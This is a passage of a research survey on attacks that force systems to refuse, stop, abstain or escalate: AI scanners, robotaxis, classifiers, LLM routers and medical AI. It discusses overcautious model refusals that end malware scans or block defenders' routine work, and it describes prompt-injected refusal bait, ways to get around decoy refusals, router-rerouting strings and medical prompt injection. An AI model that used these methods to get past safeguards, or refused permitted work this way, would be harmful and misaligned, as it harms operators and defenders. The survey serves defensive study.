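Attackers could avoid these refusals by switching to a model that doesn't refuse. For the Chinese models, changing the host might be enough. Tracebit reports success with models that it reached through Chinese providers, and in its illustration DeepSeek's service returns an error about risky content. The error seems to come from a filter at the provider, which an attacker would avoid by running a downloadable model elsewhere. An attacker could also write software that discards the planted text after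 a refusal and lets the agent continue. Even then, the alert would still be useful, because no agent in the experiment completed an attack without triggering one.

### When the agent is harmless

A context bomb can also stop an agent that is authorized to use the account. This is likely with Tracebit's texts because the company used agents doing routine maintenance in its first round of screening, so it selected the texts partly for their ability to interrupt harmless work.

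Tracebit answers that a defender can choose texts aimed at models the organisation doesn't use, and that an agent fixing a specific fault has less reason than an intruder to open every secret. Choosing texts this way fails if the attacker and the defender use the same model. Some of the defender's own tasks, such as checking all secrets for expired passwords, would also lead an agent to read the decoy.

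*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes a March incident involving a Claude agent that ran on a schedule and regularly fetched a Wikipedia talk page. Somebody posted to that page a publicly documented string that makes Claude refuse, with a remark about testing a kill switch. From then on, every session ended when the agent fetched the page.

It took twelve hours to find the cause. The sessions ended without an error message, as they might after a timeout or a programming mistake. The first clue was a series of usage policy violations in the logs, which made it look as if the agent itself had done something wrong. The person who posted the string needed only a Wikipedia account. An outsider could use Tracebit's published texts in the same way anywhere they can write something that a company's agents will read.

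### Are refusals or pipelines at fault?

John Scott-Railton, who researches spyware at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, sees the malware cases as a result of developers making models so quick to refuse that a malware author can stop them with a few alarming words. In its analysis, Socket attributes the problem more to scanners that show a file to a model "without clearly isolating the content as untrusted data".

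Both can be right, because aggressive refusals end a scan without a verdict and a badly designed scanner then counts the file as clean. The remaining disagreement is over whether the model would still refuse if the scanner clearly marked the file as material to examine.

Some of the evidence supports Scott-Railton's view. veritas explained the trick to Astra, informally marking the text as untrusted, but Astra still refused. Dan (2026), in *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs*, asked Claude to summarise an article about this kind of malware, and Claude's safeguards flagged the message. Neither case involved a scanner whose design could have been improved. Defenders also get refusals when no attacker has planted anything, which Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls the AI "safety penalty".

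Cohen's results suggest the same, at least for Claude. If a separate safety layer checks the whole input for dangerous subjects, a label such as "this is only evidence" may not affect it. Cohen still recommends marking the file as data, but didn't test whether this prevents the refusals.

The case for blaming the pipeline is strongest where a scanner fails open. Three of the models in Cohen's test analysed the file correctly, so a scanner could have consulted one of them after Claude refused. It could also have treated the refusal as an unfinished check. A company that runs a scanner can make these changes itself, but must wait for the developer to change a model's safeguards. Isolation has limits even in a careful design, however, because current models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content, as ESET points out.

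Context bombs complicate the argument for less aggressive refusals. They work because safeguards react to alarming words in material that an agent is only reading, and the same reaction makes scanners fail. If developers train models to ignore such words in files, attackers' agents will also be able to ignore them in decoys.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would prepare three versions of each file in a malware set: one unchanged, one with refusal bait and one with neutral text of the same length. They would scan every version with and without clear isolation, using a model whose safeguards they can make stricter or more lenient, and count the scans that end without a verdict.

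If Socket is right, isolation should lower the count for the baited files to that for the unchanged ones, even with strict safeguards. If Scott-Railton is right, the count should stay high until the researchers relax the safeguards. They would then also have to send the relaxed model some genuinely harmful requests to measure how much protection is lost. The result may depend on whether the model or a separate classifier blocks the scan, because a model can take account of a label that a classifier ignores. The researchers should therefore record which of the two blocked each scan.

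Such an experiment still would not show how much malware gets through in practice. For that, companies would have to publish records from scanners in use, showing how many files received no verdict and how many of those the software then let through.

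## Forcing a system to stop, abstain or call for a human

A malware scanner that ends without a verdict has failed, but many other systems are designed to stop when they are uncertain. A driverless car brakes for something in its path, and a lending model may pass an unclear application to a person. Designers choose these responses because a needless stop usually does less harm than a crash or a bad decision, but an attacker can trigger them by making the system uncertain.

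### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel stopped Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The group opposed the expansion of both services. Classical WMHT's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) describes one attack in which the car's side lights began to flash orange and the car did not move. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), a car remains frozen until someone removes the cone, and the group had stopped cars this way dozens of times within a few months.

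Neither company answered questions from the broadcaster KQED about why a cone disables the cars. Stopping may be the right response, since an object on the hood could block a car's sensors. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but a driverless car has to wait for somebody else to do it. A prank that takes seconds can therefore block a lane for much longer.

Traffic cones can still trap a robotaxi. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026, and that by early December police believed one man had egged its cars at least 30 times. According to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, he pulls his Toyota in front of a car and then traps it with cones, which Waymo's software treats as marking a no-go zone. The district attorney's office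 did not press charges because it saw no damage, though Waymo put its losses at roughly $2,000.

The Toyota would have stopped a human driver too, so the cones caused only part of the delay. The effect on Waymo is tiny, because its fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. But the attacker needed no technical skill and, at least at first, faced no penalty.

Waymo can't solve the problem by making its cars less sensitive to cones, because that would probably produce more false negatives, in which a car fails to stop for a real closure. In June 2026, the company issued a recall after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

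### Obstacles that don't exist

Researchers have also made cars brake for obstacles that exist only in the sensor data. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by how long its laser pulses take to return. The attacker's device detects a pulse and, after a chosen delay, fires its own laser back, so the LiDAR records a point where there is nothing.

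The device could place fake points only within an angle of about 8 degrees, and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, didn't recognise the resulting shapes as obstacles. Cao and colleagues therefore used an automated search to shift, rotate and stretch the group of fake points until Apollo detected a vehicle 2 to 8 metres ahead. With 60 fake points, this worked about 75% of the time.

Sixty fake points were enough to make Apollo detect a vehicle, although a real vehicle can produce a thousand. This worked because Apollo flattened the scene into a grid and lost much of the information about height, so it counted reflections from the road surface as part of the fake vehicle. One obstacle built from 20 fake points ended up with 283 points in total.

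In Apollo's simulator, a car travelling at 43 km/h responded to the fake vehicle by planning a complete stop within one second. In a second test, a car waiting at a red light did not move after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if the obstacle is at least 15 metres away.

These results show what the software would decide but not what would happen on a road, because the simulator replayed recorded data and didn't model the physics of braking. The researchers also had full access to Apollo's detection model and never tried to aim the laser at a moving car.

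*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that, unlike earlier ones, needs no inside knowledge of the detector. It reports a success rate of about 80% against several detectors, which did not account for a solid vehicle hiding whatever is behind it. Adding a check for this reduced the rate to 5.5%, and redesigning a detector around the same principle reduced it to 2.3%.

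Cameras can be fooled more simply, with images shown for a fraction of a second. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reports that two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, treated such images as real objects. When the researchers put a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, Tesla's Autopilot suddenly stopped the car. Vumetric's news item *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives the exposure times as 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye, too short for many drivers to notice.

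The Tesla and Mobileye systems date from 2020 or earlier and were built to assist a human driver, so the results are weak evidence about current robotaxis. More recent studies have extended the idea with simpler equipment. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors redirect the LiDAR's beams and create a phantom obstacle. Every successful attack triggered the driving system's obstacle stop. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres, which forced an emergency stop. Another arrangement made the car stop long before an intersection, for no reason visible to other drivers.

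*MirrorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker with a single flat mirror board at the roadside. Unlike the laser device, the board needs no electronics or timing. But the attacker can't control how the car approaches the board, so can't choose when the phantom appears.

A false obstacle can also affect cars that never detected it. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses distorted pictures that look like real vehicles from the right viewpoint. A connected car that brakes for one also broadcasts an emergency message to vehicles within 300 metres, which may then brake or change route. With 120 vehicles, the resulting congestion raised a measure of how old their safety information gets from 170 to 321 milliseconds. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) had suggested that communication between vehicles might give attackers fewer opportunities, since cars could check what they see with others. *PHANTOM*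 shows that communication could also help attackers if cars act on warnings without checking them.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) covers attacks that use projected lane markings and obstacles. It points out that the model may be working correctly during such an attack, because the false feature is physically present in the scene. Comparing sensors can help, since a projection has no depth for LiDAR to measure, but the designer must decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If one sensor is enough to stop the car, the attack still works, but if several must agree, the car may hit a real obstacle that only one of them detected.

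### Withholding an answer

A classifier stops in a less visible way, by abstaining. It gives each possible label $\ell$ a probability $p(\ell \mid x)$ for the input $x$, and answers only if the highest probability reaches a threshold $c$:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{\ell}\, p(\ell \mid x) & \text{if } \max_{\ell}\, p(\ell \mid x) \ge c \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

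Suppose a lender's model abstains whenever it is less than 80% confident. It gives an applicant a 95% chance of repaying, so it approves the application. If an attacker lowers that figure to 60%, "will repay" is still the model's best guess, but the model abstains and the applicant gets no decision.

An outsider can cause such abstentions by poisoning the training data or adding a trigger to the input. Rabanser and colleagues credit this attack to a 2023 paper by Lorenz and colleagues, in which the victim is the operator, who has to pay for more human review. In Rabanser and colleagues' own scenario, the operator deliberately lowers the model's confidence to turn away particular applicants.

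### Training a model to doubt chosen people

Rabanser and colleagues call their attack Mirage. The operator starts with an ordinary, well-trained model, picks a region of the data $\mathcal{X}_{\text{unc}}$, such as young applicants with low credit scores, and trains the model further with two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[x \notin \mathcal{X}_{\text{unc}}]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \mathbb{1}[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{unc}}]\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon(\cdot \mid x,y)\big)\Big]$$

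Outside the region, the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards confidence in the correct label $y$. Inside it, the second term pulls the model's probabilities towards a target $t_\varepsilon$ that is almost evenly spread over the $C$ possible labels:

$$t_\varepsilon(\ell \mid x,y) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell = y \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } \ell \ne y \end{cases}$$

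The small bonus $\varepsilon$ keeps the correct label the most probable. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target probability is 60% for the correct label and 40% for the other. With 20 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, it is about 19% for the correct label and 4% for each of the rest.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the chosen people easier to separate from everyone else, but if it is too small, the model starts to make mistakes about them. Values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in the experiments.

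### Proving that the doubt is genuine

Mirage leaves a trace because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 60% of the time when it reports 60%. To measure this, an auditor sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

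For each bin $B_m$, the formula multiplies the gap between accuracy and average confidence by the bin's share of the predictions. If a bin has an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 94%, the gap is 0.34. But if that bin holds only 2% of the predictions, it adds less than 0.01 to the total. The auditor therefore also needs to check each bin separately.

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on several datasets:

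| Task and targeted group | Group's share of data | Accuracy on group, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
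| Type of object in a picture: willow trees | 1.0% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error at least doubled in every case. In the loan test, the gap in the targeted bin was only 0.11, about a third of what the targeted applicants alone should produce. The bin probably also contained applicants for whom the model's low confidence was justified, which would reduce the average gap. An auditor who tolerated a gap of 0.15 in each bin would have passed this model.

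In the willow experiment, the ECE rose by 0.12, although willows that make up 1% of the data can add only about 0.01. Either the test data contained a larger share of willows, or the extra training also disturbed the model's confidence in other pictures. In the second case, a more careful attacker could reduce the side effects, which would make the attack harder to detect from the overall ECE.

A lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, or report false confidence scores. Confidential Guardian, the proposed audit, addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. It works as follows:

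1. The lender commits to a model, which fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them.
2. The lender proves what probabilities this model gives for each case in a reference dataset, preferably one that the auditor has collected.
3. A hidden calculation sorts the cases into bins and adds up the confidence and the correct answers in each.
4. The lender proves whether the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

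Mirage puts false uncertainty into the model itself, so proving that the scores came from the model would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that an operator can always build a network that changes the scores only in a chosen region.

For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case on a laptop, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the model that guesses ages from photographs, each case would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication, so 1,000 cases would take almost four days.

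The audit can only detect false doubt about people who appear in the reference data. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the targeted group from that data, so an auditor who doesn't suspect discrimination against, say, young applicants for home improvement loans may include too few of them to notice it. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat failure as a reason to investigate further.

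The proof also covers only the committed model. To rule out a switch to another model, the lender would have to prove that its decisions about real applicants came from the committed one. Even a lender with a perfectly calibrated model could discriminate afterwards, for example by slowing the review of some applicants on whom the model abstained out of real uncertainty.

### Sending cases to the wrong expert

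Besides abstaining, some systems learn which person or model should handle each case. In learning to defer, a rejector gives each available agent $j$ a score $r(x,j)$ for the input $x$ and assigns the case to the agent with the highest score. The agents may include the system's own model, other models and human specialists.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attack the rejector and leave the agents alone. An attacker looks for a slightly altered input $x'$, within a small distance $\gamma$ of the original, that changes the assignment. An untargeted attack sends the case to any unsuitable agent. A targeted attack sends it to a particular agent $j_t$:

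$$\arg\max_j\, r(x', j) = j_t \qquad \text{with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \gamma$$

One motive is money, since a specialist who charges per case could have an accomplice send them more cases. An attacker could also use the same method to overload a specialist they want to keep busy.

In the main test, a small image classifier could defer to any of three simulated experts. Each was reliable only on certain kinds of picture, and the third was reliable on very few. Without an attack, the system was right 72.8% of the time. The untargeted attack reduced this to 17.2%, and the attack that sent pictures to the weakest expert reduced it to 13.4%.

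The researchers then trained a rejector whose scores change less when the input changes slightly. Its accuracy was 49.8% and 64.8% under the same two attacks. Without an attack, its accuracy was 67.0%, lower than before this training. On two other tasks, predicting house prices and finding objects in pictures, the protection reduced performance little or not at all.

These figures measure wrong answers, which suits simulated experts who fail outside their own subject. A human specialist will usually get an easy case right, so the harm is the time spent on it and the delay to harder cases, which accuracy doesn't measure.

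### Running up the bill

Escalation can also mean passing a question to a more expensive model. A router scores each query's complexity and sends it to a cheap model if the score is below a threshold, and to an expensive one otherwise. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) made simple queries look complex by putting a short string of meaningless tokens in front of them. They found the string by trial and error, much as the jamming attack finds its documents. The same string worked on queries the attacker hadn't seen.

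The researchers set four open-source routers to send about half of all queries to the costly model. Adding the string raised that share to between 88% and 100%. Telling the router to treat a query as complex didn't work well.

Strings built for the open-source routers also affected commercial ones. On Unify, they moved 79% to 91% of the cheap model's queries to the costly model and raised the total cost by a factor of about 1.7. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings sent every query to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, while the rest had no such effect. The strings were less effective on NotDiamond, where they moved 15% to 21% of the cheap model's queries in the main test. These tests used 72 questions and models from 2024, so they can't show how the companies' current routers would respond.

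The sender loses nothing, because the answers were at least as good as before, and the operator pays the extra cost of the expensive model. An attacker may want to harm the operator or to get the expensive model at the cheap model's price.

### Filling the queue

Staff are harder to add at short notice than computing power. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says the surge also delayed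 answers on the hotline for police and firefighters.

Nobody attacked Waymo, but the failure shows what an attacker could exploit. Cars with the same software ask for help in the same circumstances, so one cause can trigger many requests at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they can proceed "more decisively", which should mean fewer requests. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

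Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the number of people answering them, but a made-up example shows how a backlog develops. Suppose a team of reviewers can handle 600 cases a day and receives 500 genuine ones. An attacker adds 300 more a day, for instance by filing false reports. The team now receives 800 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 200 a day and after ten days reaches 2,000 cases, more than three days' work.

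| Cases added per day | Daily growth of backlog | Backlog after ten days | Wait for a new case | Time to clear once the attack stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Under a day | None |
| 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 days | 10 days |
| 300 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.3 days | 20 days |

The first 100 added cases each day use up the team's spare capacity, and every case after that lengthens the queue. Recovery is slow because the team can clear only 100 old cases a day while new ones keep arriving, so ten days of attack cause a month of delays. If genuine and false cases arrive evenly mixed and the team takes them in order, 1,250 of the 2,000 waiting on the tenth day are genuine.

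To keep up with 800 cases in the same working hours, reviewers would have to spend a quarter less time on each, and they may also take alarms less seriously after seeing so many false ones. The attack is much weaker if false cases are easy to recognise. If reviewers can dismiss a false case in a fifth of the time a genuine one takes, the 300 added cases require as much work as 60 genuine ones. The daily workload is then equivalent to 560 genuine cases, and no backlog forms.

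## Forged findings and alarm fatigue in medicine

A false finding in a hospital can put a healthy person through surgery, a more serious harm than the few minutes someone loses to a false case in a review queue. Attacks of this kind on clinical AI are mostly laboratory demonstrations, so the evidence from medicine is better on the harm false positives do than on how often anyone causes them on purpose.

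### Adding a tumour to a scan

A CT scanner takes X-ray slices through the body and sends them to the hospital's image server, where a radiologist opens them. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker could alter a scan before the radiologist sees it. With a hospital's permission, they waited one night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner and the network, which they could control from the waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network without effective encryption, so the device could read and change them.

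The forging software is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. It adds a lung nodule, a small round growth that may be cancer, in four steps:

1. It picks a place in the lung and cuts a small cube out of the scan.
2. It blanks out the middle of the cube.
3. It fills the gap with a nodule that fits the surrounding tissue.
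4. It adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back.

A second network removes cancers in the same way. A cruder method pastes in a ready-made nodule. It left cut airways and mismatched noise, and a radiologist recognised all ten scans forged this way.

Mirsky and colleagues then gave 80 scans from a research collection to three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering. The researchers had added nodules to 30 scans and removed cancers from another 30. They also tested a screening model that had won a 2017 competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

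| Reader | Nodules added: diagnosed with cancer | Cancer removed: declared free of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

None of the four found cancer in the ten unaltered healthy scans. They therefore gave false positives in 0 of 40 readings without an attack and 119 of 120 with one. The paper reports success rates of 99.2% for insertion, including the model, and 94% or 95.8% for removal, although its patient counts come to 89%.

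In a second test, the radiologists knew about the attack. Insertion still worked 70% of the time, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. Only five scans in this test had added nodules, so neither figure is precise. The radiologists also raised many false alarms about tampering.

None of the experiments let the attack affect a patient's care. A second scan at another hospital would probably expose the forgery, but if the attacker's software stayed on the first hospital's network, it could alter the follow-up scans too. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could simulate a nodule's growth.

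### Teaching radiologists to be suspicious

Forged mammograms (breast X-rays) gave less one-sided results. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect breast cancer and then attacked it with GAN-made forgeries. Among images the model had classified correctly, adding cancer fooled it on 209 of 319 normal images (65.5%), and removing cancer fooled it on 42 of 44 cancer images (95.5%). The model was a fairly weak target, since even without an attack it flagged 12% of normal images and missed 41% of cancers.

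Five breast radiologists also judged whether images were real or fake, without making a diagnosis. They recognised between 30% and 71% of the images with added cancer. They then studied 100 real images beside their forged versions and repeated the test with new images. Two became clearly better at spotting added cancers and one became worse.

One of the two readers who improved, from 53% to 72%, also mistook more genuine images for fakes. She called 36% of the real cancer images fake before the training and 69% afterwards. The second figure comes from one reader and 39 images, but it suggests a serious side effect, because a doctor who expects forgeries may dismiss real tumours. Zhou and colleagues think hospitals could tolerate false alarms about forgery because they would only prompt further checks, but that depends on somebody making the checks promptly.

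### Who would profit

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that medicine gives people unusually strong financial reasons to manipulate AI. They attacked three classifiers, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, with changes to the images too small for a person to see. With full access to a classifier, they made it misclassify every image, so it labelled every healthy patient as ill. When they built the attack on a separate copy of the model, accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 94.9% to 15.1%, with the errors including both false positives and false negatives.

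Such changes fool only the machine. A doctor looking at the picture still sees healthy tissue, so the attack makes most sense when the doctor is the attacker. American dermatologists earn more by doing more procedures, and one in Florida went to prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that tries to prevent such fraud by paying only when an AI system confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter borderline images so that the system always agrees. An eye specialist could get the same result for every patient by sticking a patterned patch on the camera lens.

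Other people would profit from the opposite error. An insurer might want fewer patients to qualify for surgery, and a drug company might want tumours to look smaller at the end of a trial. Mirsky and colleagues add motives unrelated to billing, such as getting a political candidate to withdraw by faking a cancer diagnosis. They also describe a patient who adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan to claim on an insurance policy.

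The weak point in the billing argument is that simpler fraud already works. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security research on medical AI, describes "phantom billing" for services that patients never received, and cites a US case with 193 defendants and $1.6 billion in losses. Someone who can bill for an operation that never happened has little need to forge an image. The incentive to forge one grows only if insurers start to require confirmation from an AI system. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would do this, but could not yet show it.

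### Forgeries with ordinary image editors

Forging a scan has become much easier since 2019, when Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) often needed only a written instruction to an image editor. They used ten editing models, including the general-purpose Nano-Banana and GPT-Image, to add disease to 30,000 healthy chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs and remove it from 30,000 diseased ones. An AI model checked the edits while the researchers refined their instructions, so the size of the collection doesn't show how many edits would fool a radiologist.

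*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at real X-rays and entirely artificial ones made with ChatGPT. Only 41% noticed anything artificial before they learned the purpose of the study. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%.

An entirely artificial X-ray is harder to slip into a patient's record than an edited one, because a hospital can compare it with the patient's earlier images, which Finlayson and colleagues note are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An artificial X-ray would better suit a fraudulent lawsuit over an invented fracture, a risk the study's lead author mentions. Software that looks for forgeries offers limited help so far. *HexMIL* (2026) reports that current detectors still struggle with images from generators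 they were not trained on.

### Pushing language models towards more care

A language model can recommend needless scans without any forged image. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave models real patients' notes together with a malicious instruction to recommend unnecessary tests. These are the results for GPT-4o:

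| Test | Recommended without attack | Recommended with malicious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 30% | 94% |
| Ultrasound | 43% | 94% |
| CT | 64% | 90% |
| X-ray | 60% | 90% |

Fine-tuning the model on poisoned answers had a similar effect and hardly changed its scores on general medical questions. Yang and colleagues counted recommendations and did not judge whether each patient needed the scan. But the notes were the same in both columns, so the instruction must account for nearly all of the increase.

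The attacker needs control over the prompt or the training data, which an insider or a supplier is more likely to have than a stranger. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer ones among them were not reliably safer. Llama 3.3 was easier to manipulate than Llama 2.

Somebody who can only write to the model can try to mislead it by adding irrelevant medical details to a patient's case. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes an automated tester that does this, for example by mentioning a diagnosis that belongs to somebody else. The tester tries to make the model apply these details to the patient and wrongly recommend a scan, antibiotics or emergency care.

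Models also make this kind of mistake without an attacker. In telephone triage, a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, found that language models working without guidelines had rates of over-triage, or choosing more urgent care than the case required, of up to 44%. On a subset of the cases, making the model work through the nurses' guidelines cut the rate from as much as 50% to at most 2%. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their recommendations when the patient's wording changes in medically irrelevant ways. An attacker could look for wording that reliably makes a model recommend an ambulance.

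Researchers have paid more attention to missed urgent cases than to false alarms. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) describes missed urgency as typically more concerning than "conservative over-triage". That is reasonable for a single patient, but it leaves out the other people who wait while an ambulance responds to a false alarm.

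Studies of prompt injection in medicine similarly focus on harmful advice. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, got models to recommend unsafe treatment in 94.4% of trials, but did not try to make them withhold good advice. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, also tested for harmful advice, but warned that defences based on refusing can make a model less useful for harmless clinical questions.

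Evidence on induced refusals in medicine is thin beyond the poisoned chatbot that turned away South Asian patients. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025), in *VSF-Med*, tried denial-of-service prompts on models that interpret chest X-rays, and the models' vulnerability scores rose by only 0.033 standard deviations. The test could easily have missed an effect, because the prompts used nested loops but the researchers capped each reply at 100 tokens, which left a model little room to get stuck. The paper also reports two very different levels of agreement between the AI judges that did the scoring, with correlations above 0.82 in one place and between 0.22 and 0.76 in another.

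Accidental refusals of medical questions are rare, at least in benchmarks. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of 3,600 questions in nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A hospital that tracked refusals would therefore probably notice an attack that blocked even a few per cent of questions.

### What a false finding sets off

The radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment also agreed that a third of the cases in which they had found nodules needed a biopsy or surgery immediately, and that every case needed follow-up. These were only recommendations, but they show what a patient with a forged nodule would face.

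Follow-up usually starts with another scan, which exposes the patient to more radiation. A lung biopsy is riskier because the needle can make the lung collapse. If the sample is healthy, the doctor may suspect that the needle missed the nodule and order further tests. Meanwhile the patient lives with the fear of having cancer. Mirsky and colleagues point out that this fear may be all the attacker wants, since a frightened candidate can withdraw from an election before any treatment begins.

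Forged findings also delay care for other patients. A forgery takes milliseconds to make, while the radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. If 30 people with forged nodules each had three follow-up scans, reading them would take 15 hours that the radiologists could have spent on people who were ill.

### Alarms that nobody answers

False positives can also harm patients by changing how staff respond to the next alarm. Monitors in intensive care units sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or another vital sign leaves a set range. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* cites an international standard under which an alarm is actionable if someone is expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity among staff that leads to a "delayed,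 inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response.

The same paper puts the actionable share of intensive-care alarms below 23%. But a non-actionable alarm is not always a false positive, since a patient's oxygen may really have dipped and then recovered within seconds. This helps to explain why published figures differ so much:

- *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% false.
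- *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a false share of 86% to 99.5%.
- *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* gives 80% to 99%, but for alarms that are "false and/or clinically insignificant".

The second figure probably includes valid alarms that needed no action, and the third explicitly includes them. Under either definition, most alarms in most of these counts require no action from a nurse.

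Staff adapt to this by answering alarms more slowly, or by silencing, disabling or ignoring them, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%.

The link to deaths is less certain. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites FDA figures of 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004, and 73 in four months of 2010. The 2010 figure came from a survey, so the apparent near-tripling of the yearly rate may only reflect a different way of counting.

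Alarm-related deaths can also have causes other than fatigue, such as a device that failed or was set wrongly. The FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have attributed some deaths to alarm fatigue, but their counts include no comparison with similar wards that had fewer false alarms. The counts are good evidence that ignored alarms can kill, but they don't reliably show how often fatigue is the reason.

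Simple arithmetic shows how extra alarms could cause misses even if staff never became tired of them. Suppose a ward has $N$ alarms a day, of which $A$ are actionable, and staff can answer only $c$ of them promptly. If they can't tell in advance which alarms matter, the expected number of actionable alarms that they answer late or not at all is

$$A\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right).$$

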